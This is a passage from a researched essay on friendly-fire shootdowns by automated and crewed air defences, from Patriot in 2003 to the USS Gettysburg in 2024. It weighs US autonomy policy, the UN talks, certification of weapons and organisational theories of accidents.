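| No automatic fire at aircraft | US Army guidance when Patriot entered service | None, because the Patriot tracks were labelled as missiles and a person fired at PS752 |
| Limits on targets, area and duration | Scharre; the Red Cross in general terms | Might have protected the Tornado's route home, or kept automatic mode off when the F/A-18 was hit |
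| No weapons their users cannot understand or predict | Bode and Watts; the Red Cross | Could have kept Patriot's automatic mode from a commander who misunderstood it |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Stop Killer Robots; the Red Cross; the UN human rights office | None |

### The 2003 withdrawal of Patriot's authority to fire

After Nathan White's death on 2 April 2003, the Air Force required Patriot crews to get its permission before firing. The rule was a wartime test of a severe restriction. It left the computer unchanged and moved the decision to fire from the battery to people with a wider view of the air campaign.

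The new rule certainly lowered the risk of another shootdown, since a battery that may not fire cannot hit anything. But the lack of further shootdowns is weaker evidence of the rule's effect than it seems. The war began on 20 March, and there were two shootdowns in the first 14 days. At that rate, even without the rule, we would expect about two more in the remaining 16 days of the Defense Science Board's 30-day count, with roughly a one-in-ten chance of none. That estimate rests on only two accidents, and the danger may have changed as the war went on.

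Any harm the rule did is equally hard to measure. By Hawley's account, it took Patriot out of the fight while Iraq was still firing. On 7 April, an Iraqi missile hit the command post of a US Army brigade south of Baghdad, killing soldiers and two embedded journalists. That attack does not prove that the rule led to deaths, because there may have been no Patriot battery in a position to stop the missile.

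The two shootdowns killed three airmen, while the Scud at Dhahran killed 28 soldiers. By a rough calculation, if the commanders' rule prevented two more such shootdowns, it saved more lives than it risked only if its chance of letting through another strike like Dhahran was below 3 in 28, or about one in nine. The real decision involved much more than deaths, including whether pilots would trust their own side's defences. Such a rule may well be reasonable against an enemy with few missiles left, but it is much harder to defend against one that can still fire many.

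The episode is fair evidence that a blanket restriction can disable a defence, but the Air Force did not try narrower limits, so it is poor evidence against them. The Army later added a control that requires the battery's own operator to consent to each engagement, which takes much less time than a call to another service.

### What happens in a mass attack

Even that quick consent may become impossible when enough weapons arrive together. In one recent attack, on the night of 6–7 September 2025, Ukraine's air force counted 810 Russian drones and decoys and 13 missiles, though they were spread across the country and over several hours.

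How hard it is for operators to review every target depends on the kind of incoming weapon. A low-flying drone that crosses a ship's radar horizon 28 kilometres away at 50 metres per second takes more than nine minutes to arrive. An operator who needs 15 seconds to judge each target could review about 37 drones in that time, ignoring how long the interceptors take to fly. If 100 drones came at once, one operator would leave 63 unexamined, but three could just about review them all. Extra operators would help less against supersonic missiles. A crew with 15 seconds for everything could give each operator one missile, but someone would still have to divide up the targets and coordinate the shots, which would use up the time.

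Approving each target individually therefore takes up much of a crew's time in a mass drone attack and can be impossible in a mass missile attack. Such attacks also wear crews down over a whole night, which is not included in the arithmetic. Operators could approve targets in groups of ten, but they would then be judging each group as a whole and could easily miss a friendly aircraft among the drones.

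American military planners expect the pace of warfare to increase. The Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that planners foresee a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. This describes what planners are preparing for, in attack as well as defence, and is not evidence that manual control has already failed.

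Automation on the attacking side also puts pressure on defenders. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom, in *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, cites a Washington Post report that the US military used an AI chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If an opponent can plan strikes at that rate, defenders may face more of them at once and get less rest in between.

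Most supporters of restriction can accept part of this objection. They already tolerate weapons like Phalanx, and a commander could switch on automatic mode for a short time, in a defined area, once a large attack has begun. A person would still decide when and where the weapon fires automatically, though nobody would approve the individual shots. But this arrangement offers the least protection to friendly fighters sent up to help shoot down the drones, because they would be flying in the same area while automatic mode was on.

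The objection therefore rules out requiring a person to approve every shot, but it has little force against limits on where and when the automation runs. It also does not justify leaving automatic mode on during a quiet night with an occasional missile and thousands of friendly flights, which is closer to what Patriot faced in 2003.

### What American policy requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons autonomy*, the 2012 version was meant "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks. It listed human error, software errors and breakdowns between people and machines among the possible causes of failure. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, also defines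 risk in terms of probability and consequence.

The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explains that those who use the weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the laws of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The policy already includes limits on area and duration, under which a weapon should complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further instructions.

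Developers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. According to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*, this review is in addition to the testing required of all weapons.

The Pentagon exempts supervised air defence from the extra review by senior officials, but not from the rules on testing and human judgement. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that they select equipment, not people, as targets. A Patriot battery protecting an air base seems to qualify. The Pentagon thus treats supervised defence as the familiar and acceptable case, an assumption that Bode and Watts dispute.

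In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the 2023 directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Defense News was still citing the 2023 version in mid-September, so the rules on human judgement may be about to change.

Other changes favour speed. On 28 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone weapons to troops faster. Under it, officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and finish legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A branch of the armed forces may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* notes that the memo leaves the rules for operating these weapons unchanged.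 The memo could still affect safety, because a system that was safe at one site may meet very different air traffic at the next, and the review can't be repeated unless somebody recognises that as a material change.

A restriction that depends on officials checking a weapon works only if they do the checking, and a written policy does not guarantee that they will. The GAO surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons, for a report in October 2026. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts. The ten projects were among more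 than 300, and several were at an early stage. The principles also come from a memo that is less binding than Directive 3000.09.

### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states and they make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

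In September 2026, a group of government experts settled on elements of a possible agreement but left open whether it would be legally binding. The text lost several provisions on the last day. According to Glavcom, three people familiar with the closed sessions told The Washington Post that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours getting them removed. The deleted provisions included requirements that AI systems act predictably and reliably, and that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

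These provisions mattered to the case for restriction. The Red Cross wants the law to require predictability, and a human check on targets is close to the capacity for scrutiny that Bode and Watts consider essential. Without either provision, a country could sign the agreement and leave its air defence crews with the same yes-or-no choice.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formally negotiating a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The month before, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority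 can pass a resolution but cannot bind the states that vote against it.

The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, A News reported. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are understandable. The conference agreed for the first time to draw up an international instrument on these weapons, but states that oppose binding limits can still veto them in 2028.

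## The case for relying on tested machines rather than operators

Doubts about human supervision can also support relying more on the machine, rather than limiting automation. If an operator's veto is unreliable, armed forces could test the machine until they have good reason to trust it, and depend less on the veto.

### Certifying the weapon in advance

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who once flew F/A-18s for the US Navy, argued for relying on tested machines rather than operators in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* in 2019. She thinks "meaningful human control" is too vague to be useful. It could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches it until impact and can call it off. She doubts that either gives the person much control, because they are usually short of time, under stress and overloaded with information. Even someone paying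 full attention takes about half a second to see a problem and react.

Cummings instead proposes "meaningful human certification" of both the target and the weapon. Senior commanders would certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. To certify the weapon's design, the manufacturer and the armed forces would have to prove in rigorous tests that the weapon identifies targets, handles unexpected events and follows the rules of engagement significantly better than people do in similar circumstances.

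Cummings's example of a weapon that already passes is the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can fly more than 1,000 miles and navigates by a digital map of the scene. She considers it much more accurate than a pilot against a well-mapped building. But an accurate weapon can still be sent to the wrong target. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates and a review had missed the error. The GPS-guided bomb went where people had sent it, which is why Cummings wants the choice of target certified too.

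She was much less confident about moving or unexpected targets. Image-recognition software could fail to recognise a bus lying on its side, and she concluded that people should keep identifying such targets for now. She made that judgement in 2019, and the software has improved since, but her standard still applies. If a machine proved better than people, she thinks armed forces would have a duty to use it.

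Cummings wrote mainly about offensive weapons, but her test could also apply to air defences. Patriot would probably have failed it in 2003, because the Army's own trials had already shown the system misclassifying tracks. A strict certification requirement would therefore restrict a weapon until it passed, so in practice Cummings is closer to the restriction view than their disagreement about human control suggests.

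### Human judgement before the decision to fire

CNA (2018), a non-profit American research organisation, studied military operations and also came to doubt last-second decisions. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case in 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw four figures digging on a ridge where an earlier attack had come from. They thought one was carrying a weapon, and their commander approved an attack, but the figures were girls cutting grass with sickles.

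CNA proposes making fewer decisions under that kind of pressure. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan planned operations with more attention to civilians. It studied normal daily life in an area before acting there, and it placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery less. Civilian casualties fell, and neither the missions nor the force's own safety appeared to suffer. CNA's report doesn't separate the effect of these changes from everything else happening in the war, so how much they helped is uncertain.

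The report applies the same reasoning to Nathan White's death. By CNA's account, an AWACS radar aircraft was tracking his F/A-18 and reporting it as friendly, but the Patriot operators never matched this to their own track. CNA identifies several earlier points at which people could have prevented the launch, and none required faster reactions at the console. Planners had not set up corridors for returning jets, the AWACS crew was not working towards a shared picture of the airspace, and the battery did not consult higher commanders who might have known more.

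Cummings and CNA both want human judgement to come earlier, and think that a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than people might become obligatory. Cummings would require the weapon to meet a standard before anyone uses it, and would hold its manufacturer responsible for the result. CNA relies instead on what it calls a "safety net" of planning, policy, testing and shared information, and would introduce autonomous weapons in easier settings before harder ones. It wants armed forces to keep comparing rates of mistaken attacks once the weapons are in use.

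CNA's approach would have helped more in the F/A-18 case, because air corridors and a shared picture of the airspace can protect a jet even when the missile battery's software is wrong. But the surrounding organisation has to do a lot to make that approach work. Certification at least gives someone a definite point at which to refuse the weapon.

### The USS Vincennes

The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 is the best-known example used to argue for trusting a machine over its crew. On 3 July 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser equipped with Aegis, was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus A300 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iran's air force also kept F-14 fighters at that airfield. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 and broadcast warnings, but got no reply. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers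 authorised the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's data recordings to compare what Aegis had measured with what the crew said at the time. Aegis had shown the aircraft climbing steadily, and it was at about 12,000 feet when the ship fired its missiles. But in the last minutes, crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The airliner was also transmitting a civilian identification code, but one operator reported a military code associated with F-14s. The investigators thought he had left his equipment querying the area around the airfield and had picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

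Fogarty's team blamed the altitude error mainly on stress and expectation. The crew was in a gun battle, had been told that F-14s were at Bandar Abbas, and knew that an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark* the year before. Once someone had called the track an F-14, people may have unconsciously altered what they read to fit an attack. If so, they misread instruments that were correct, as someone who prefers tested machines would expect. But David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS *Sides* nearby, later wrote that he had not considered the aircraft a threat.

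Later analysts offered a different explanation, based on track numbers. The *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner 4474, while the *Sides* labelled it 4131. When the data link matched the two tracks, the airliner kept the number 4131, and 4474 went to a distant American jet that really was descending. Rogers reportedly asked what 4474 was doing, and anyone who looked up that number would have given him data for the jet instead of the airliner. If this explanation is right, the computer network helped cause the error, and the remedy is to stop reusing numbers or to make each change obvious. However, the explanation is a reconstruction, and it does not account for the false military code.

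The displays may have contributed too. The large screens in front of Rogers showed an aircraft's position and heading, but not its altitude. Operators had to read the altitude from a small text display, and nothing indicated whether it was rising or falling, so they had to remember one number and compare it with the next in the middle of a battle. Fogarty's report itself recommended looking for a way to show climbing and descending on the large screens, and Ding uses the missing indicator to support his view that designers consult operators too late.

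These explanations are compatible, since a stressed crew is more likely to misread a poor display or miss a changed number. But they favour different remedies, and only the first clearly favours removing the crew. Even on that explanation, Aegis's correct altitude reading did not establish that the aircraft was an airliner. In an automatic mode, Aegis would have fired or held fire according to the criteria its crew had entered. The passengers might have lived if those criteria had included the climb and the civilian code, but the result could have been the same if they had covered only an unidentified aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas.

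### The Black Hawks in 1994

Operators can misidentify a target even without a confusing computer like the one on the *Vincennes*. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots were patrolling a no-fly zone that the United States enforced over northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. They flew close enough to look at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, but mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot both down, killing all 26 people aboard.

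An AWACS aircraft was supervising the zone. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, one of its crew had given the helicopters permission to enter, but the controller talking to the F-15s did not know this. One government investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

No automated weapon chose these targets, so the case is good evidence that limiting automation would still leave plenty of friendly fire. It is weaker evidence that a machine would have done better. Investigators found that the helicopters were transmitting an identification code intended for use outside the zone, because nobody had told their crews to change it. A machine that relied on that code would also have received the wrong code from both aircraft. Good image recognition might have distinguished a Black Hawk from a Hind, but only if someone had tested it on helicopters seen briefly from above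 against a mountain valley.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. The US military's first statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), said "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

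Many people assumed that "air defenses" meant Patriot. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, and drew a warning about automated weapons from the incident. It also noted that a Wall Street Journal report attributed the incident to a fighter jet instead, and that the cause might never become public.

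People familiar with the incident soon said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. An unnamed American official told the Journal that a single pilot had launched three missiles, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reported. An unverified video that seems to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E supports this account. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) that he could imagine one accidental launch but not three.

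Iranian pilots said on state television in June that they had bombed an American camp in Kuwait from two low-flying jets, and that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting at their allies. The pilots had an obvious interest in claiming credit. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, wrote that the claim that one F/A-18 shot down all three jets was uncorroborated. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that the official inquiry was still open in late September. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, attributes the losses to friendly fire without further explanation.

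| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly fire destroyed three F-15Es | CENTCOM; Congressional Research Service | Confirmed |
| Kuwaiti forces were responsible | CENTCOM, which says Kuwait acknowledged the incident | Confirmed |
| One Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot shot down all three | Unnamed officials; unverified video | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| A Kuwaiti Patriot battery shot them down | Early rumour and commentary | Unconfirmed, and now less likely |
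| Why the mistake happened | No published finding | Unknown |

If the F/A-18 account is right, the accident was, like the shooting down of the Black Hawks, a mistake by a pilot close to his targets. That would weaken any argument against automation that relied on it. But nobody outside the inquiry knows what the pilot saw, what his controllers told him or whether the F-15Es were answering identification queries, so it would be just as premature to cite the accident as a reason to replace pilots.

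### Comparing people with machines

People's errors in these cases do not show that a machine would make fewer in the same conditions. Some of the figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. In CNA's count for Iraq in 2003, fratricide accounted for 19 of the 109 US casualties, or 17 per cent, but that share is high partly because Iraqi forces inflicted so few. Comparisons between people and machines can also be unfair to people because, as Bainbridge observed, designers automate what they can and leave the harder tasks to people.

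A fair comparison has to count both the mistakes that operators stop and the mistakes that they add. The earlier formula, p × (1 − c), covers only the machine's mistaken proposals that the crew fails to catch. If the crew also starts mistaken attacks of its own at a rate a, the total is

p × (1 − c) + a.

If the machine fires alone, all of its mistaken proposals (p) become attacks. A crew catches a share of these (c) but also starts some mistaken attacks itself (a), so removing the crew reduces mistaken attacks only if a is larger than p × c. For example, if the machine makes 10 mistaken proposals in 10,000 and the crew catches only 30 per cent, the crew prevents three mistaken attacks. Removing it helps only if it would have started more than three itself.

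The *Vincennes* shootdown may be an example of operator error, since the crew fired on an aircraft that their own system showed climbing rather than descending to attack. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 came from machine error. No public record gives the rates of both kinds of error for the same weapon in the same conditions, so neither side can prove that its approach is safer. Comparing these rates also leaves out missiles that get through because an operator hesitated, which would count in the machine's favour.

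Testing the machine by itself may also mislead, because people behave differently around a weapon they believe to be precise. CNA cites a study of Afghanistan which found that the rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times as high for drones as for crewed aircraft, even though drones carried excellent cameras and precise weapons. This was partly because the drones' reputation for precision had led forces to adopt inadequate procedures, and partly because information passed through too many people. The finding applies to one period of one war, but it suggests that certifying a weapon could encourage the same carelessness.

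### A fault that every battery shares

Certified machines can still fail together if they share software, as Scharre warned, whereas crews usually make mistakes one at a time. If 40 batteries each meet a similar ambiguous track, and each crew independently has a 1 per cent chance of firing wrongly, there is about a one-in-three chance of at least one mistaken attack and almost no chance of a dozen. If the batteries instead fire automatically, with a 1 per cent chance that their common software contains a fault triggered by such a track, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 40 fire wrongly, and otherwise none do.

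Both cases average 0.4 mistaken attacks, but a commander could reasonably fear the second more. A certificate does not reduce this risk unless the tests happen to include the track that triggers the fault, because the same approval covers every copy.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. Crews with the same training can share a mistake too, and Patriot crews in 2003 had all learned to trust the system. Forty batteries would also rarely meet the same track at the same time. Machines have an advantage once someone finds the fault, because one software correction can go to every battery, while retraining hundreds of operators takes much longer and works less evenly.

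### Who is responsible for a certified weapon

Critics of autonomous weapons worry that nobody will be answerable if a certified weapon fires without an operator's approval and kills the wrong people. The operator may have done nothing wrong. The commander who switched it on can point to the certificate, the certifier to the tests, and the manufacturer to the specification.

Keeping a person in charge has not reliably ensured that someone is held accountable. The US Navy punished nobody for Flight 655, although the United States paid $61.8 million to victims' families in 1996 without accepting legal liability. After the Black Hawk shootdown, one AWACS officer was court-martialed and acquitted. In both cases, though, investigators could ask the people who made the decisions what they had believed. With a machine, investigators may learn from its logs which criteria a track met, but they still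 have to trace who chose those criteria, perhaps years earlier.

Cummings tries to meet the objection by moving responsibility to the people who build and approve the weapon. The United States indemnifies arms manufacturers against battlefield accidents, and she would abolish that protection, especially for autonomous weapons. Companies would then have a strong financial reason to look for faults before the weapon entered service. But they might also refuse to build some useful weapons, or charge much more for them. The threat of a lawsuit also works best when a company has made an identifiable mistake. It would be much harder to apply to something like Patriot's overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, because the software worked as designed.

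## Whether better training and organisation prevent these accidents

About half of the known causes of the 2003 Patriot accidents were problems with training, rules or command. Armed forces can improve all of these without rewriting the software or restricting automatic fire. Researchers disagree about how much such improvements can achieve.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

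In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident even if everyone running them is competent. He called such an accident normal because it follows from how the system is built, not because it happens often.

Perrow's theory applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily detect. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that people have little chance to stop a failure from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are fairly easy to follow.

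Air defence can be both complex and tightly coupled, the conditions in which normal accident theory expects accidents. In the F/A-18 shootdown, a false track combined with the standby precaution in a way the tactical director did not see, and the system fired before anyone could sort out the confusion. The Tornado shootdown fits the theory less well, because the Patriot crew had about a minute and many of the causes were ordinary omissions. Hawley still calls both shootdowns normal accidents and expects that similar mistakes will remain possible.

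Armed forces can loosen the coupling to some extent by using semi-automatic mode. But when a supersonic missile is close to a ship, the speed of the attack determines how quickly the crew must respond.

Other researchers studied "high-reliability organisations", which run hazardous technology with very few accidents. According to Kahn and colleagues, they first developed the idea on aircraft carriers. Hawley also includes air traffic control and nuclear submarines. People in these organisations look for small errors and correct them before they grow, an attitude Hawley calls "intelligent wariness". He does not think Patriot units have ever met this standard. Crews find it hard to stay wary all the time, and several of the successful organisations had to build their own culture, which often put them at odds with the larger institution.

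The two theories are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Scharre, who accepts Perrow's argument, writes that militaries can reduce the risk of accidents in such systems but never eliminate it, and that over a long enough period failures are inevitable. If p is the chance of a mistaken attack on any one deployment, the chance of at least one in n deployments is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

That chance reaches 50 per cent after about 700 deployments if p is one in 1,000, and after about 7,000 if p is one in 10,000. An accident is inevitable in Scharre's sense either way, but in the second case the navy might well retire the weapon before one happens. Good organisation could therefore be very valuable even if Perrow is right.

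Evidence could still count against either theory. Perrow's would look weaker if organisations with the same equipment and similar missions had very different accident rates, or if accidents nearly always came from faults that people already knew about and could have repaired. The high-reliability theory would look weaker if observers had judged an organisation highly reliable and it then had a serious accident that its methods should have prevented. Observers would have to make that judgement before the accident, because investigators can almost always find some carelessness afterwards and may conclude that the organisation was never reliable.

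A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a type of ship completes 100 deployments without a mistaken attack, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent per deployment, because even at that rate the chance of a clean record is about one in twenty. Ding objects to both theories because he traces many accidents to procurement.

### How the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis

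The US Army and Navy can be roughly compared because they run similar air defence systems in different ways. Kahn and colleagues made this comparison in November 2024. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both identify tracks and fire without a person's approval, but the services taught their crews to use these functions differently.

| | Patriot in the Army | Aegis in the Navy |
|---|---|---|
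| Automatic identification | One mode labels the tracks | Crews can separately switch on rules for IFF queries, for labelling tracks and for removing false ones |
| A person must fire | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| The system fires unless stopped | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement by default, under 2002 guidance | A person approves each engagement in peacetime |
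| Work of the crew | Largely accepted the computer's labels in 2003 | Several qualified sailors help to identify a track, even with automation on |
| Training | Quick reactions, set drills and trust in the system | Constant practice, with warnings that equipment may fail |

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a US Navy commander, is the source for the peacetime practice in the table. It describes a captain who sets Aegis to require an operator's permission before it engages. It also cites Scharre's book *Army of None* on a ship's key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch, which disables the missile launchers. On a Patriot battery, by contrast, automatic mode was already the starting point under Army guidance, though the crew and battalion staff entered many of the settings.

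Montgomery describes a fictional captain who loses his ship because supersonic missiles arrive less than five seconds after the alarm. She argues that peacetime training teaches sailors to trust human judgement over the machine, but in war their survival may depend on trusting the machine. A navy that wants sailors to be able to do both has to train them for both and recognise when to switch.

The Army's habits affected its crews even when a person made the final decision. Kahn and colleagues write that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and that an operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. Hawley writes that the batteries in the F/A-18 case were in automatic mode, so this operator was presumably involved in the Tornado case. If so, semi-automatic mode gave the operators a chance to question the identification before firing, but their training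 had taught them not to.

The evidence does not show that the Navy's approach is safer. The two services had different jobs in 2003, and Patriot's job of stopping ballistic missiles required more automation. A cruiser also has more trained people to examine a track than a Patriot control station does. Nobody has published the number of correct and mistaken decisions for each system. The crew of the *Vincennes* also shot down an airliner despite the Navy's preference for human judgement.

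The Navy's training material also failed to prepare crews to handle unreliable IFF equipment under time pressure. A 1991 manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warned that the equipment might well be faulty, and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to investigate a track that did not reply. But if time was short and no correct reply came, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", even though faulty equipment could be the reason.

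### The USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, a month after that comparison appeared, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The cruiser was escorting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* during fighting with the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that was attacking ships with drones and missiles. The American Homefront Project (2025) reported that the cruiser had the latest version of Aegis. Its captain was responsible for the carrier group's air and missile defence.

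The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the evening from its 152 pages:

| Time (UTC, 21 December) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier group launches planned strikes |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign strike jets to air defence |
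| 23:25 to 23:26 | The *Gettysburg* fires one missile at each of two F/A-18s |
| 23:25 | The group's legal officer notices friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
| About 23:30 | The group's battle watch captain has still given no order to cease fire |

The first jet was a tanker returning to the carrier. Its two crew members saw the missile launch and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected before it hit and survived with minor injuries. The crew of the second jet, which the tanker had recently refuelled, saw the explosion and then another missile heading towards them. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the pilot lit the afterburners and told his colleague to wait "one more second" before ejecting. The missile's motor burned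 out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

Nothing the ship's crew did saved the second jet. The near miss is almost as serious as the shootdown when judging the crew's ability to catch a mistake, because it came about a minute later and the first launch had not led them to stop.

### What the ship's crew did not know

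The *Gettysburg* identified the jets as Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. Several sources of information should have corrected the mistake, but most were unreliable that night. The ship's IFF equipment had failed intermittently during the cruise. At times it displayed out-of-date replies or did not show encrypted Mode 5 replies. The Link 16 data link had performed badly for weeks. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. The cruiser had also reduced its own radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored the coverage only shortly before the engagements.

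TWZ reports that the sailors on duty did not know the IFF system was not working, because nobody had properly reported the problem up the chain of command. They had labelled the two jets "unknown" and believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so they took the lack of a friendly reply as a sign of danger. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had interpreted a missing reply in the same way.

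As a simplified example, suppose a crew has four independent ways to recognise a friendly jet: IFF, Link 16, a radar aircraft and a list of who is still flying. If each works nine times in ten, all four will miss a friendly jet once in 10,000 cases. If the first three are out of action, only the list is left, and it will miss one in ten. That is a thousand times the risk, but a crew that has not heard about the failures has no reason to be more careful.

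Better crew training could not have corrected the technical fault. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the service had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on fixing deficiencies in Aegis. But somebody could have told the sailors on watch, at no cost, that the equipment was failing.

### How the carrier group had trained

The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the carrier group it was defending, and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. It took no part in planning that day's strikes. The carrier's air wing produced an air defence briefing that the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved, and not every unit received it.

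The group's joint exercise before the deployment had also been short. One official told the investigators that he would have liked a group sail "longer than two days". Crews had worked through a list of tasks without stopping to see what went wrong and try another way. Hawley similarly complains that Patriot crews' training before 2003 aimed more to certify them for duty than to develop their skill.

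The captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators he was surprised when commanders reassigned the strike jets to air defence, and he called his superiors about it. He evidently knew the plan had changed, but this did not help his team keep track of the aircraft as they came back. Some messages during the return went unacknowledged.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, weak cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. Having several people see a track provides little protection if they all start from the same false belief or none of them challenges the captain.

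According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), the investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Kahn and colleagues had used the Navy as their example of a service that favours human decisions, so this finding weakens the favourable picture of Aegis. Its crews can also suffer from automation bias, regardless of the instructions in their manuals.

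Hodges handed over command on 30 January 2025. Marine Corps Times reports that the Navy relieved him, but naval officers also use "relieved" for a routine handover, and the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes an ordinary ceremony after nearly two years in the post. The Navy has not said whom it punished. An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* said only that the measures could range from making someone requalify for a job to proceedings under military law.

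### Whether it was a normal accident

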